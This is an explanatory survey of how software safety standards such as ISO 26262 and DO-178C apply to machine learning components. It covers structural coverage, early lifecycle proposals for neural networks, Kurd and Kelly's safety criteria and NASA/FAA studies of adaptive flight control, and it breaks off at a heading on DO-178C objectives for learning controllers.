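# Gap Analyses of Software Safety Standards for Machine Learning

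## What software safety standards require and how machine learning differs

A software safety standard sets out what developers must do, and what evidence they must produce, before software may control something that can injure people. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and DO-178C covers aircraft. The committees that wrote them had in mind programs that people write line by line. But functions such as spotting a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image increasingly depend on machine learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Since the 1990s, researchers, regulators and industry committees have produced gap analyses, in which they go through an existing standard item by item and assess whether such a component can comply.

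### The V-shaped cycle

Manufacturers can judge many physical parts by sampling and statistics. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, noted that the usual statistical methods do not carry over to software, and that nobody had yet defined an objective test measure of software quality. Safety standards therefore regulate how people build software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain that the automotive standard rests on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. This principle does not depend on measuring the finished program's error rate.

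Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. A car project starts at the top left with a hazard, such as following another vehicle too closely. The team sets a safety goal to prevent the hazard and refines it into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then separate requirements for hardware and software. It derives an architecture from the software requirements, a design for each unit from the architecture, and code from the unit designs. At every step down, someone verifies the new document against the one above it. Testing goes back up the right side of the V, starting with single units, then units joined together, then the whole software against its safety requirements.

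Completing the V model produces a chain of documents that links each piece of code to the hazard it helps to prevent. Developers present this chain in a safety case, a written argument that they carried out the steps with adequate rigour. The chain is valid only if developers fully specify, at each level, what the level below must do.

### ISO 26262 Part 6

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. How much it requires of a developer depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. The development team assigns each hazard an ASIL during a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The hazard's safety goal inherits that level, as does every requirement derived from the goal. A requirement with no safety significance is marked QM, for quality management, and needs no safety measures.

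For each phase of the V, Part 6 contains tables of methods, meaning individual techniques, with a grade for each ASIL. Two plus signs mark a method as highly recommended, one plus sign as recommended, and an "o" means that the standard takes no position for or against. The table for handling errors in the software architecture, which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce from the 2011 edition, is typical:

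| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced but safe service after a fault, is highly recommended from ASIL C upward. Independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job so that one can replace another, is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

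Salay and Czarnecki count 83 such methods in Part 6, including 8 coding guidelines, 10 practices for designing and writing units, 8 ways of verifying a unit's design and code, and 3 coverage metrics for unit tests. Coding rules and design practices help prevent faults, and reviews and tests help find them. Error-handling methods like those in the table keep remaining faults from causing a failure. An ML component could in principle be part of a redundant architecture like any other unit. The coding rules are harder to apply to ML because many concern features of a programming language, such as variable names.

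The current edition is the second, ISO (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. The German standards body DIN lists a working draft of the next edition, begun in October 2024, on its project page *Road vehicles*.

### DO-178C

The American aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote DO-178C. *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces its history (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The first version appeared in 1982. Revision B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992 and established the present levels A to E. Revision C, finished in 2011, was an update because the committee had instructions to stay compatible with revision B where it could. Much of the text against which analysts now assess neural networks therefore dates from 1992.

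DO-178C sets objectives, each stating one thing the developer must show. It also describes activities for meeting them, but Holloway and Graydon point out that these are only suggestions, since a developer may propose others. DO-178C mostly specifies results, whereas ISO 26262 specifies techniques, so DO-178C leaves developers more room to use new methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, a way of showing that software meets the law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant using DO-178C for this purpose should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

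That level, the Design Assurance Level (DAL), follows from the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The test-tool vendor Rapita Systems and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) give the same number of objectives for each level:

| DAL | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
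| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The requirements increase most between Level D and Level C. At Level D, the developer shows that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, properly refine the requirements on the whole system, and that the executable program complies with them. This mostly does not examine the steps in between. Level C adds objectives for those steps, covering low-level requirements and source code. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it directly. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of setting x to twice the value of y, which one programmer might code as 2 * y and another as y + y. Level B adds decision coverage and requires independence,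 meaning that someone other than the developer carries out certain checks. Level A requires independence for more checks and adds the strictest coverage measure.

Traceability links these layers in both directions. Every system requirement assigned to software traces to high-level requirements, then to low-level requirements, then to code, and every line of code traces back to a requirement that justifies it. A requirement or line of code that lacks such a link is suspect.

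Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning that connects DO-178C's objectives to safety, but in many places they found none. Neither the standard nor its companion document of explanations gives a reason why meeting a particular group of objectives should be enough, so the two researchers had to add an unsupported statement that it is. This complicates any gap analysis, because an analyst who wants to know whether a neural network could serve an objective's purpose must often guess what that purpose is. Structural coverage is one of the few areas where the committee wrote down its reasons.

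### Structural coverage and a worked example of MC/DC

Developers working to DO-178C derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. These tests can show that the program does what it should, but not that it does nothing else, because code that corresponds to no requirement may never run during testing. Structural coverage analysis addresses this by measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. Unexecuted code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

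The measures differ in strictness, as three lines of an invented warning program show:

```
if too_low or too_fast then
    sound_warning;
end if;
```

The whole expression after "if" is a decision, and "too_low" and "too_fast" are its conditions. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and a single test with the aircraft too low achieves that. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test in which neither condition holds. Yet these two tests would also pass on a faulty program in which the programmer had forgotten about speed. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own, and it takes three tests:

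| Test | too_low | too_fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | no |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in height and give different outcomes, so height alone can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for speed, and test 2 would expose the faulty program.

Suppose a programmer added "or test_mode" to the first line while debugging and left it there. No requirement includes a test mode, so no requirements-based test switches it on. The coverage analysis shows a condition that never affected the outcome, and the developer must remove or explain it.

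In general, MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with 36 or more conditions in real avionics code. For 36 independent inputs, MC/DC requires at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would require about 69 billion tests, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

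### MC/DC and the forward pass of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The forward pass is the calculation that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through all the layers to an output. Its code is short:

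```
for each layer k do
    x := f(W[k] * x + b[k]);
end for;
```

Here W[k] and b[k] hold the weights and biases of layer k, and f is the activation function. Any single input runs every line.

Whether MC/DC requires more than one test depends on the activation function f. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) considers two cases. With a smooth function such as the inverse tangent, a neuron contains no branch, so one test satisfies MC/DC for the whole network. The popular ReLU function returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which puts an if-then-else into every neuron. The paper calls MC/DC intractable in this case because the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

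MC/DC concerns the conditions within one decision. A ReLU has only one condition, so each neuron needs just two tests, one with a positive sum and one without. The number of tests grows exponentially only under a stricter requirement, that the tests exercise every pattern of active and inactive neurons across the network. A hundred neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns. Neither requirement helps an assessor, because a modest set of images will usually meet the weaker one and no test campaign could meet the stricter one.

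Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input executed all of the code but activated fewer than a tenth of the neurons. A network's behaviour depends on its weights and biases, which a coverage tool treats as data. If a developer loads the weights of another network of the same shape, the program will behave quite differently, but one input will still run every line. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give a deeper reason why code coverage is less informative for neural networks. A programmer writes a condition such as "too_low" to represent a situation in the world, but nobody can prescribe what a single neuron should represent, and researchers can only try to find out afterwards.

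Several groups have therefore looked for a measure that would do for neurons what MC/DC does for conditions. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests pushes above some threshold. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC's idea of independent effect. The results have been poor for safety purposes. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with one MC/DC-inspired measure on an image classifier, using 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Some inputs were adversarial, meaning they had been altered to fool the network. Test sets with more of these inputs tended to score lower on coverage, with a correlation of −0.54, whereas a useful measure would have scored them higher. The experiment covered only one network and one method of attack, but newer evidence from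 language models agrees with it. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, and the error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more. The criteria did track the diversity of a test set in most configurations, which is useful for assembling tests but does not reveal unintended functions, as structural coverage in DO-178C is meant to do.

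### How developers train and deploy a model

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, divides the development of an ML component into data management, design and implementation. It covers only learning that is supervised, meaning that the training examples come with correct answers, and offline, meaning that training ends before the system enters service, so the model stays fixed in operation.

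In the first stage, data management, developers collect examples, discard faulty ones and label the rest with the right answers, such as the position of the runway in an image. They then divide the examples into training, validation and test sets. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the model on the training set, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts its weights slightly each time to reduce a single measure of error. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and settings. They keep the test set back until the end to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new inputs. In the implementation stage, they convert the finished model into a form that runs on the computer in the car or aircraft. The classical V has no place for the data and training steps, so EASA and the company Daedalean have redrawn it as a W-shaped process that includes them.

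The test at the end yields a statistical bound on the difference between the model's true error rate *r*, over all inputs it might meet, and its error rate *r̂* on the samples. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of the available guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, *r* and *r̂* differ by at most some ε, which depends on the number of samples, on δ and on the complexity of the model. For a test set not used in training or selection, ε does not depend on complexity, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) for *n* independent samples. With 10,000 test images and 95 percent confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that errs on 2 percent of the test images may have a true error rate of 3.4 percent.

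Even this holds only while the inputs in service resemble those in the test set. Salay and Czarnecki warn that conditions can change after deployment, and that dangerous situations are rare and so may hardly appear in the data. A model can therefore perform well on average but poorly in the situations the safety requirement is meant to cover.

### Two assumptions under strain

Both standards assume that developers can fully specify the software's behaviour and that people can read its implementation. Machine learning makes both assumptions harder to satisfy.

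A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is adequate at the top level of the V model, where it traces to an obvious hazard. The next level down, however, requires a description of a pedestrian exact enough to program from. Nobody has one, which is a large part of the reason for training a machine learning model. Developers can often write a partial specification, a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

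Training examples have to supply whatever the specification leaves out, but they are a weak substitute because a training set covers only the cases it contains, while a specification covers every input that fits its terms, possibly infinitely many. Training also does not verify the model, since it fits the model to those same examples.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues found that their training data showed what networks should do in the recorded situations but did not determine what they would do in a dangerous one. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same highway data to suggest manoeuvres to a car, after checking that the data contained no dangerous manoeuvres. They then calculated the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest with another vehicle on the left, covering all permitted inputs rather than a sample. Among the networks for which the calculation finished,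 this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all of the networks met the safety requirement.

Reviews, walk-throughs and above all traceability depend on the assumption that code is readable. A reviewer can ask which requirement any line of an ordinary program serves, but Vidot and colleagues note that a trained network is a large arithmetic expression whose weights do not correspond to particular requirements. Some models are easier to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki mention Bayesian networks for weather prediction, whose parts can represent familiar quantities such as temperature.

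The two assumptions, that software has a full specification and a readable implementation, can fail separately. A network trained to reproduce a known formula has a full specification but an unreadable implementation. If a pedestrian detector were readable, a reviewer could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. A neural network that interprets camera images has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Under DO-178C, the resulting difficulties should be greatest from Level C upward, where the objectives on low-level requirements and source code begin.

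### The four verdicts of a gap analysis

An item in a standard can receive one of four verdicts in a gap analysis. The item is satisfiable as written if a developer can meet it for a trained model without any change to its wording. For instance, DO-178C requires an unambiguous label on every version of every configuration item, and developers can label a file of weights just as they label a file of code. An item is adaptable if it makes sense for a trained model after some rewording. Salay and colleagues put the walk-through in this category because reviewers cannot step through raw weights as they would through a program.

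The other two verdicts are easy to confuse. An item is not applicable if it refers to nothing in a trained model. For example, ISO 26262 recommends against using one variable name for several purposes, but a neural network has no variable names in that sense. An item is unsatisfiable if it applies but nobody can meet it. The requirement to trace every part of the implementation to a low-level requirement is plausibly unsatisfiable, because a network's implementation still needs to be justified but no known method produces the links.

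A developer can strike an inapplicable item off the list, but an unsatisfiable item blocks approval until the regulator accepts other evidence in its place. An analyst who marks an item "not applicable" because it mentions code, when its purpose still matters, leaves a real gap out of the count. For example, the rule on variable names is meant to help people understand the program and notice mistakes, and reviewers of a neural network need that help more than most.

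Analysts could reach three of the four verdicts on MC/DC. One who reads the objective literally, with a smooth activation function, will find it satisfiable with one test. Another may call it not applicable because the forward pass contains no meaningful decisions. The committee's stated reason for measuring coverage was to gain assurance against unintended functions, and a third analyst may conclude that code coverage gives no such assurance, so the objective is unsatisfiable. Salay and colleagues sort methods into only three classes, "Ok", "Adapt" and "N/A", so their scheme has no separate class for a method that applies but cannot work.

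## Lifecycle proposals for neural networks from the 1990s and 2000s

The earliest researchers on this problem asked how a neural network could pass through the usual safety process and what that process would need in addition, rather than scoring a standard item by item. They had small networks in mind, typically a multilayer perceptron, which has a few layers of neurons, each feeding the next. Companies kept such networks in advisory roles, where a person or another system made the final decision. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, attributed this restriction to the lack of any convincing safety argument.

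Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that no "rigid" specification method existed for networks, meaning one not open to misinterpretation. Engineers usually manage a complex design by splitting it into parts, and a network is hard to split usefully. Proving that a network conforms to its specification could therefore be difficult even with a rigid method, although Morgan and Austin found it tempting to expect this to be relatively easy because a network is simple compared with ordinary software. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, also found no established method for checking systems that contain networks.

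In a doctoral thesis from Rio de Janeiro, *Redes Neurais Artificiais em Sistemas Críticos quanto à Segurança*, Comerlato (2002) found fewer than ten works that dealt directly with certifying neural networks. The thesis discusses two of them in detail, one by Peterson and one by Bedford, Morgan and Austin.

### Peterson's verification process

Peterson's "Foundation for neural network verification and validation" (1993) started from the verification and validation of ordinary software rather than from a safety standard. Verification compares each product of development with the one before it, and validation compares the finished system with its users' needs. Peterson regarded a network as partly non-deterministic software. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, but its developers cannot predict its output for an input they have not tried, so they cannot write complete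 requirements at the start.

In Comerlato's account, developers first check that the problem suits a neural network. They need accurate training examples, usually hundreds, and ideally as many again for testing. The training examples must represent all the inputs the network will receive in operation. Next, the developers write down the goals, known constraints and measures of success. Some constraints can be exact, but the network may not reach the goals. The developers then build and train the network, changing its structure and retraining as needed. Peterson thought this took little effort, but Comerlato objects that analysing the results takes considerable effort.

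Evaluation draws on the statement of goals, the documented test samples, the record of how the developers built the network, qualities desirable in almost any system, human experts in the task, and prospective users. The developers write the final specification only after this evaluation. It gives the range of inputs for which the network reaches a stated accuracy, and the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Most of its performance figures are statistical, such as an error rate over a region of inputs. Finally, the developers demonstrate the network to the customers on new data, perhaps the customers' own, and an independent team tests it.

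The proposals thus kept requirements, testing and independent review from ordinary software, but completed the specification at the end, which was new. This late specification is a weakness for safety because it is written from test results and so describes whatever the network does, including its faults. Only the goals and constraints set at the start can show that the network does the wrong thing. In the V-shaped cycle, the specification is written first and can therefore expose a fault in the program.

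### What a certifying standard would need

Bedford, Morgan and Austin (1996) asked what a standard would need to contain before anyone could certify a neural network for safety-critical use. They wanted a high level of safety without requirements that developers could not meet. They started from existing practice for critical software, and Comerlato describes how they adapted its main activities.

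Verification normally compares a module with its written specification. A neural network, they argued, has no written specification of performance, because the specification is implicit in the training data. Verification therefore tests generalisation, or whether the network has learned the principles behind its examples. Validation still tests the whole module in its operating environment, but the testers should explore the entire input space, including the values the network would receive if a module feeding it failed. The testers must still be independent of the developers.

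The proposal also kept two established ways to find hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start from a fault, such as a broken sensor, and work forward to its consequences. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies a list of guide words to a design to find ways it could depart from its intended behaviour. A standard for neural networks would have to supply the guide words and specify who investigates which part of development. Both analyses require data on how the network operates, so developers would have to plan for them from the outset. Comerlato notes that the proposal gives no reason for choosing these two techniques.

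Bedford and colleagues also thought that testing deserved more weight for networks than for ordinary software. An ordinary program has far too many discrete states to test them all, and testing one reveals little about the next. A network calculates with weighted sums, so testers have better grounds for assuming that it behaves similarly between two tested points.

This argument needs a limit on how fast the output can change. If a change of size *d* in the input alters the output by at most *L* × *d*, then each test also bounds the output near the tested point. Testing ten values of every input in every combination takes 10³ tests for a network with three inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs. *L* may also be too large for the bound to be useful. Cordeiro (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recalls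 Szegedy's discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a network's classification. Bedford and colleagues made their argument conditional on adequate coverage of the input space, which no test campaign can provide for camera images.

### From process documents to safety arguments

Early practice fell well short of these proposals. Comerlato cites an assessment of existing applications, which found that developers tended to neglect documentation, specification and the testing of their assumptions. None of the applications had a quantitative objective in its specification.

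Rodvold (1999) proposed a software development process model for networks in critical applications, and Pullum, Taylor and Darrah later wrote fuller guidance on checking networks. Kurd and Kelly cited Rodvold's model as an example of lifecycles that treat the network as a black box and omit hazard analysis. They also criticised an existing lifecycle for safety-critical networks because it relied on a complete specification at the outset, although developers turn to training largely because they lack one. They thought it overemphasised matters such as memory and running time and underemphasised what the network computes.

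These complaints reflected a distinction between two kinds of safety argument. A process-based argument relies on developers having carried out certain steps, while a product-based argument relies on evidence about the finished system. Kurd and Kelly considered process evidence weak unless someone could explain how each step made the network safer. Working later with Austin, they applied the same criticism to the 1996 proposal, which Austin had co-written, because many of its requirements concerned team management and coding. The objection also applies outside neural networks, since ISO 26262 relies largely on the rigour of the process.

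### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, took their idea of a safety case from the British military's Defence Standard 00-55, which requires a reasoned justification based on objective evidence. For the analysis of hazards they used ARP 4761, a set of guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft systems. They arranged their criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function. It rests on four others:

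| Criterion | Claim | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The network computes the desired function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of individual neurons and weights |
| G3 | Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable as it learns | Limits on learning, derived from hazard analysis |
| G4 | It tolerates faulty inputs | Detection and suppression of inputs outside a validated region |
| G5 | It does not create hazardous outputs | Output monitors or bounds |

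A hypothetical network that sets an engine's fuel flow, on a scale from 0 to 100, shows how G5 leads from claim to evidence. Engineers carry out a hazard analysis and conclude that a flow below 20 could stop the engine and a flow above 80 could overheat it, so they define any output outside that range as hazardous. They then add a limiter that replaces each network output *y* with min(max(*y*, 20), 80). The evidence for G5 consists of the hazard analysis, which justifies the two limits, and the usual reviews and tests of the limiter. The limiter is ordinary software, so its developers can specify it fully and trace every line to a requirement without anyone having to understand the network.

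The limiter enforces a partial specification, and its usefulness depends on the task. A flow of 70 may be right during take-off and dangerous on landing, so useful limits might have to vary with the situation. A pedestrian detector has no fixed set of safe outputs, because "no pedestrian" is correct on an empty road and potentially fatal on an occupied one. Kurd and Kelly allowed for a second definition, under which an output is hazardous if it departs from the target function. But to use that definition, an assessor needs to know the target function, which is the missing specification.

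The safety argument therefore depends most on G2. Kurd and Kelly argued that analysts could not satisfy G2 by studying outputs alone, for example by varying the inputs and recording the effect. They wanted analysts to look inside the network and relate its parameters to a meaningful description of its function. Their paper sets out the claims and suggests kinds of evidence, but it does not work through a safety case for an actual network.

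### A lifecycle built around readable rules

Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a development process to make that inside view possible. It relies on "hybrid" networks, whose structure represents if-then rules. Algorithms can translate rules into neurons and weights, and extract rules from a trained network. The process has the shape of a W as it moves between rules and network, and it differs from the later W-shaped process of EASA and Daedalean. Its steps run as follows:

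1. Developers state the requirements informally and accept that they are incomplete.
2. Experts in the application write down what they know as rules. Analysts identify the hazards and examine how each rule could contribute to one, adding rules where necessary to prevent particular hazards.
3. An algorithm converts the rules into an initial network.
4. Developers train the network on data, which may add neurons that represent new rules. Between rounds of training, analysts extract the current rules and check them. They correct a hazardous rule by hand or prepare further training data.
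5. After this training, analysts extract the refined rules and determine how far each may safely change.
6. Developers put the rules back into the network. Further learning can adjust them within the agreed limits but cannot alter the network's structure, and it may continue in service.
7. Developers can extract the rules again at any time, for maintenance or to study changes in the environment.

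The hazard analyses in steps 2, 4 and 5 came from ordinary safety engineering and kept their purposes. Applying them to extracted rules, and doing so between rounds of training, was new. Rules that correspond to identifiable neurons would also restore some of the traceability that an ordinary network lacks.

In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute published guidelines for checking expert systems, which are programs that reason from explicit rules, and assumed that the same principles extended to neural networks. Comerlato rejected that assumption in a thesis, because a neural network's knowledge lies implicitly in its connections and weights. A hybrid network would remove much of this difference between neural networks and expert systems.

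*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) later applied a constrained network of this kind to jet engines. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) based its model on fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the speed is high" can hold to a degree. Constraints derived from hazard analysis limited what the network could learn. Comerlato, by contrast, had excluded any network that learns in service, because its response to the same input can change over time.

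### Assumptions that failed in larger networks

Readable rules suit a network whose inputs are a few named quantities, such as speed and temperature. An expert can write a useful rule about speed but not about the brightness of one pixel. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) explain in *Safely Entering the Deep* that deep networks learn their own features directly from the data, which greatly reduces the need for experts to define them. These networks may have hundreds of millions of weights, so engineers cannot check them as they would source code. Kurd and Kelly's process depends on experts to supply the first rules and judge the extracted ones, and experts could do little of either for a camera-based detector.

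The generalisation test that Bedford and colleagues proposed cannot settle cases that the training data leave open, such as the dangerous situations in which the highway networks of Cheng, Diehl and colleagues differed widely. The simplicity of individual neurons also did not make conformance easy to prove. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, describe formal verification as extremely challenging for networks that interpret camera images. Such a network can have millions of neurons, and engineers struggle even to write constraints that describe the images it should handle. Morgan and Austin's rigid specification method also took far longer than they might have hoped. Researchers now have a common format, VNN-LIB, for stating the properties that verification tools should check, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB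 2.0*, found that the format's first version lacked a precise syntax and semantics.

Bounding outputs remained more practical as networks grew, because a limiter does not depend on the size of the network. Borg and colleagues describe a later automotive version called the safety cage. This independent mechanism monitors sensor inputs and triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop, when the vehicle is about to leave its safe operating area. Its proponents argued that manufacturers could then develop the complex driving function under ordinary quality management and apply a higher ASIL only to the much simpler cage.

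## NASA and FAA studies of neural networks and adaptive flight software

A safety cage suits a car because a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs control at every moment. NASA intended its Intelligent Flight Control System, tried on a modified F-15 fighter, to use neural networks to help maintain control after damage, such as a stuck rudder or a missing control surface. The system contained one network whose weights stayed fixed in flight and another that kept learning. Whether a network keeps learning in flight largely determines which demands of a standard are hard to meet, and most later NASA and FAA studies concentrated on one type or the other.

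### The two networks of the F-15 project

A flight controller needs data on how the aircraft will respond to its controls. Engineers express this response as coefficients, such as how strongly a given movement of the tail pitches the aircraft. The coefficients vary with speed, altitude and the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002) describes a pre-trained network on the F-15 that reproduced 26 of these coefficients. The network's developers trained it on an existing aerodynamic database and then froze its weights. A second network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, received the stored coefficients together with estimates from the sensors, and adapted in flight as the aerodynamics changed.

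The pre-trained network had an unusually exact specification. It had to run about 40 times a second, fit into 512 kilobytes of permanent memory, and keep its largest errors below about 15 percent of a coefficient's range and its root-mean-square error below about 5 percent. The developers used 34 training sets with roughly 500 to 100,000 records each. They also had a detailed simulation of the aircraft that gave the right answer for inputs outside the training data. Developers of a pedestrian detector have no comparable source of right answers. The network's developers placed many test points between the training points, for example at 6.25 degrees where the training data had 5 and 7.5, to check that the network gave reasonable outputs there.

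Even this specification was incomplete. It covered speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6 and altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet but left out the landing configuration. The software replaced any input beyond these limits with the nearest permitted value, so an aircraft at 2,000 feet would have received coefficients for 5,000 feet. The developers narrowed the flight conditions for parts of the network that produced large errors or grew too big, but no data existed on which parts these were. An assessor therefore could not have told where each part was valid, a failure of ordinary documentation that a better learning algorithm would not have fixed.

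NASA flew the pre-trained network as Class B software, its category for experimental vehicles. According to Mackall and colleagues, the specification contained only some of the information required for Class A software, the category for crewed flight vehicles.

### Additions to a general software standard

Mackall and colleagues described DO-178B but did not go through its objectives. They started from IEEE/EIA 12207, a general standard for software life cycles, and set out what each phase needed in addition for a neural network:

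| Phase | Main additions |
|---|---|
| System requirements and architecture | A specification of the network and its connections to other systems |
| Software requirements | Type of network, learning algorithm, inputs, outputs, acceptable errors and training sets |
| Design | Checks on the network's structure, its smoothness, the scaling of its inputs and the rule for ending training |
| Code | Modular network code, with tests of its internal paths as well as its outputs |
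| Integration | Checks that data reach each network in the form it expects |
| Validation | Simulators of increasing realism, simulated failures of every input, and evaluation by pilots |

Several of the design checks cover ways training can appear to succeed when it has not. A low average error can hide poor performance in one part of the flight envelope, so testers should also record the largest error. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error may round to zero even though the true error is not zero. The guidance also gives a rule of thumb that a network with *W* weights and a tolerated error *e* needs about *W*/*e* training examples, or 100 per weight for an error of 1 percent. An error of 5 percent requires 20 per weight, so the smallest F-15 training sets, with about 500 records, would have supported only about 25 weights.

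The advice on code is less convincing. NASA researchers had divided the network's code into modules, and Mackall and colleagues concluded that testers could examine its internal paths like those of any other program. Testers can do this, but they learn little from the paths about behaviour that depends on the weights.

They had much less to offer for the network that learned in flight, because NASA was still looking for suitable methods. They suggested comparing different versions of the software, inspecting graphs of its output and testing along the boundaries between the regions it had learned. They also called for a stability proof, for which the F-15 project planned to use a Lyapunov function. This function equals zero at the desired state, is positive everywhere else and falls with every step, as a ball loses height while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. If engineers can find such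 a function for a learning rule, they don't have to test every path the rule might take to know that it will settle.

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility also hired the Institute for Scientific Research to write a comprehensive guide to checking adaptive systems, because no standard for neural networks existed. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, which Taylor edited in 2006, collected promising methods as a first step. The guidance that Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published in 2007 is part of the same line of work, which kept the existing verification process and added tasks for neural networks.

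### Why learning in flight conflicts with certification

Aircraft have long used a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling, in which a controller switches between settings that engineers calculated beforehand. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) noted that controllers with true learning algorithms had never reached commercial service despite five decades of research, and blamed the certification process. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) thought that standards such as DO-178B work well in conservative fields, where committees can build on long experience, and probably less well where innovation outpaces that experience.

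*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) traces the conflict between adaptive systems and civil certification to the principle that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies conducted the study for NASA. They surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation, grouped them by approach, and identified the certification gaps for each group, whereas most gap analyses examine a standard clause by clause.

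*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, found that the hazards of adaptive algorithms differ considerably, which is a good reason to consider them separately. A neural network that learns in service may adapt to noise in its feedback or adapt too slowly to keep the aircraft safe. If it can also add neurons, it may grow too large for the computer to finish each calculation on time. Reflective software, which rearranges its own structure while running, can miss deadlines because it has moved computing resources elsewhere. A genetic algorithm produces candidate solutions through random variation and selection. It would mainly be used in development, where engineers can check the selected solution before it is used in flight.

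The safety of adaptive software depends as much on its task as on its algorithm. When the software only estimates a quantity to save fuel, engineers can set a safe range for the estimate and switch to a fixed value if it leaves that range. When the estimate feeds a control law, even an error within the range can make the aircraft less robust, and a sudden switch to the fixed value may be dangerous. In direct adaptive control, the software changes the controller's own parameters in response to the aircraft's behaviour. Engineers may then have neither a safe range nor a backup controller, and the case for safety may rest entirely on analysis done before deployment. Direct adaptive control could also help most after severe damage, because it may be the only way to keep the aircraft stable.

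### DO-178C objectives for a controller that learns

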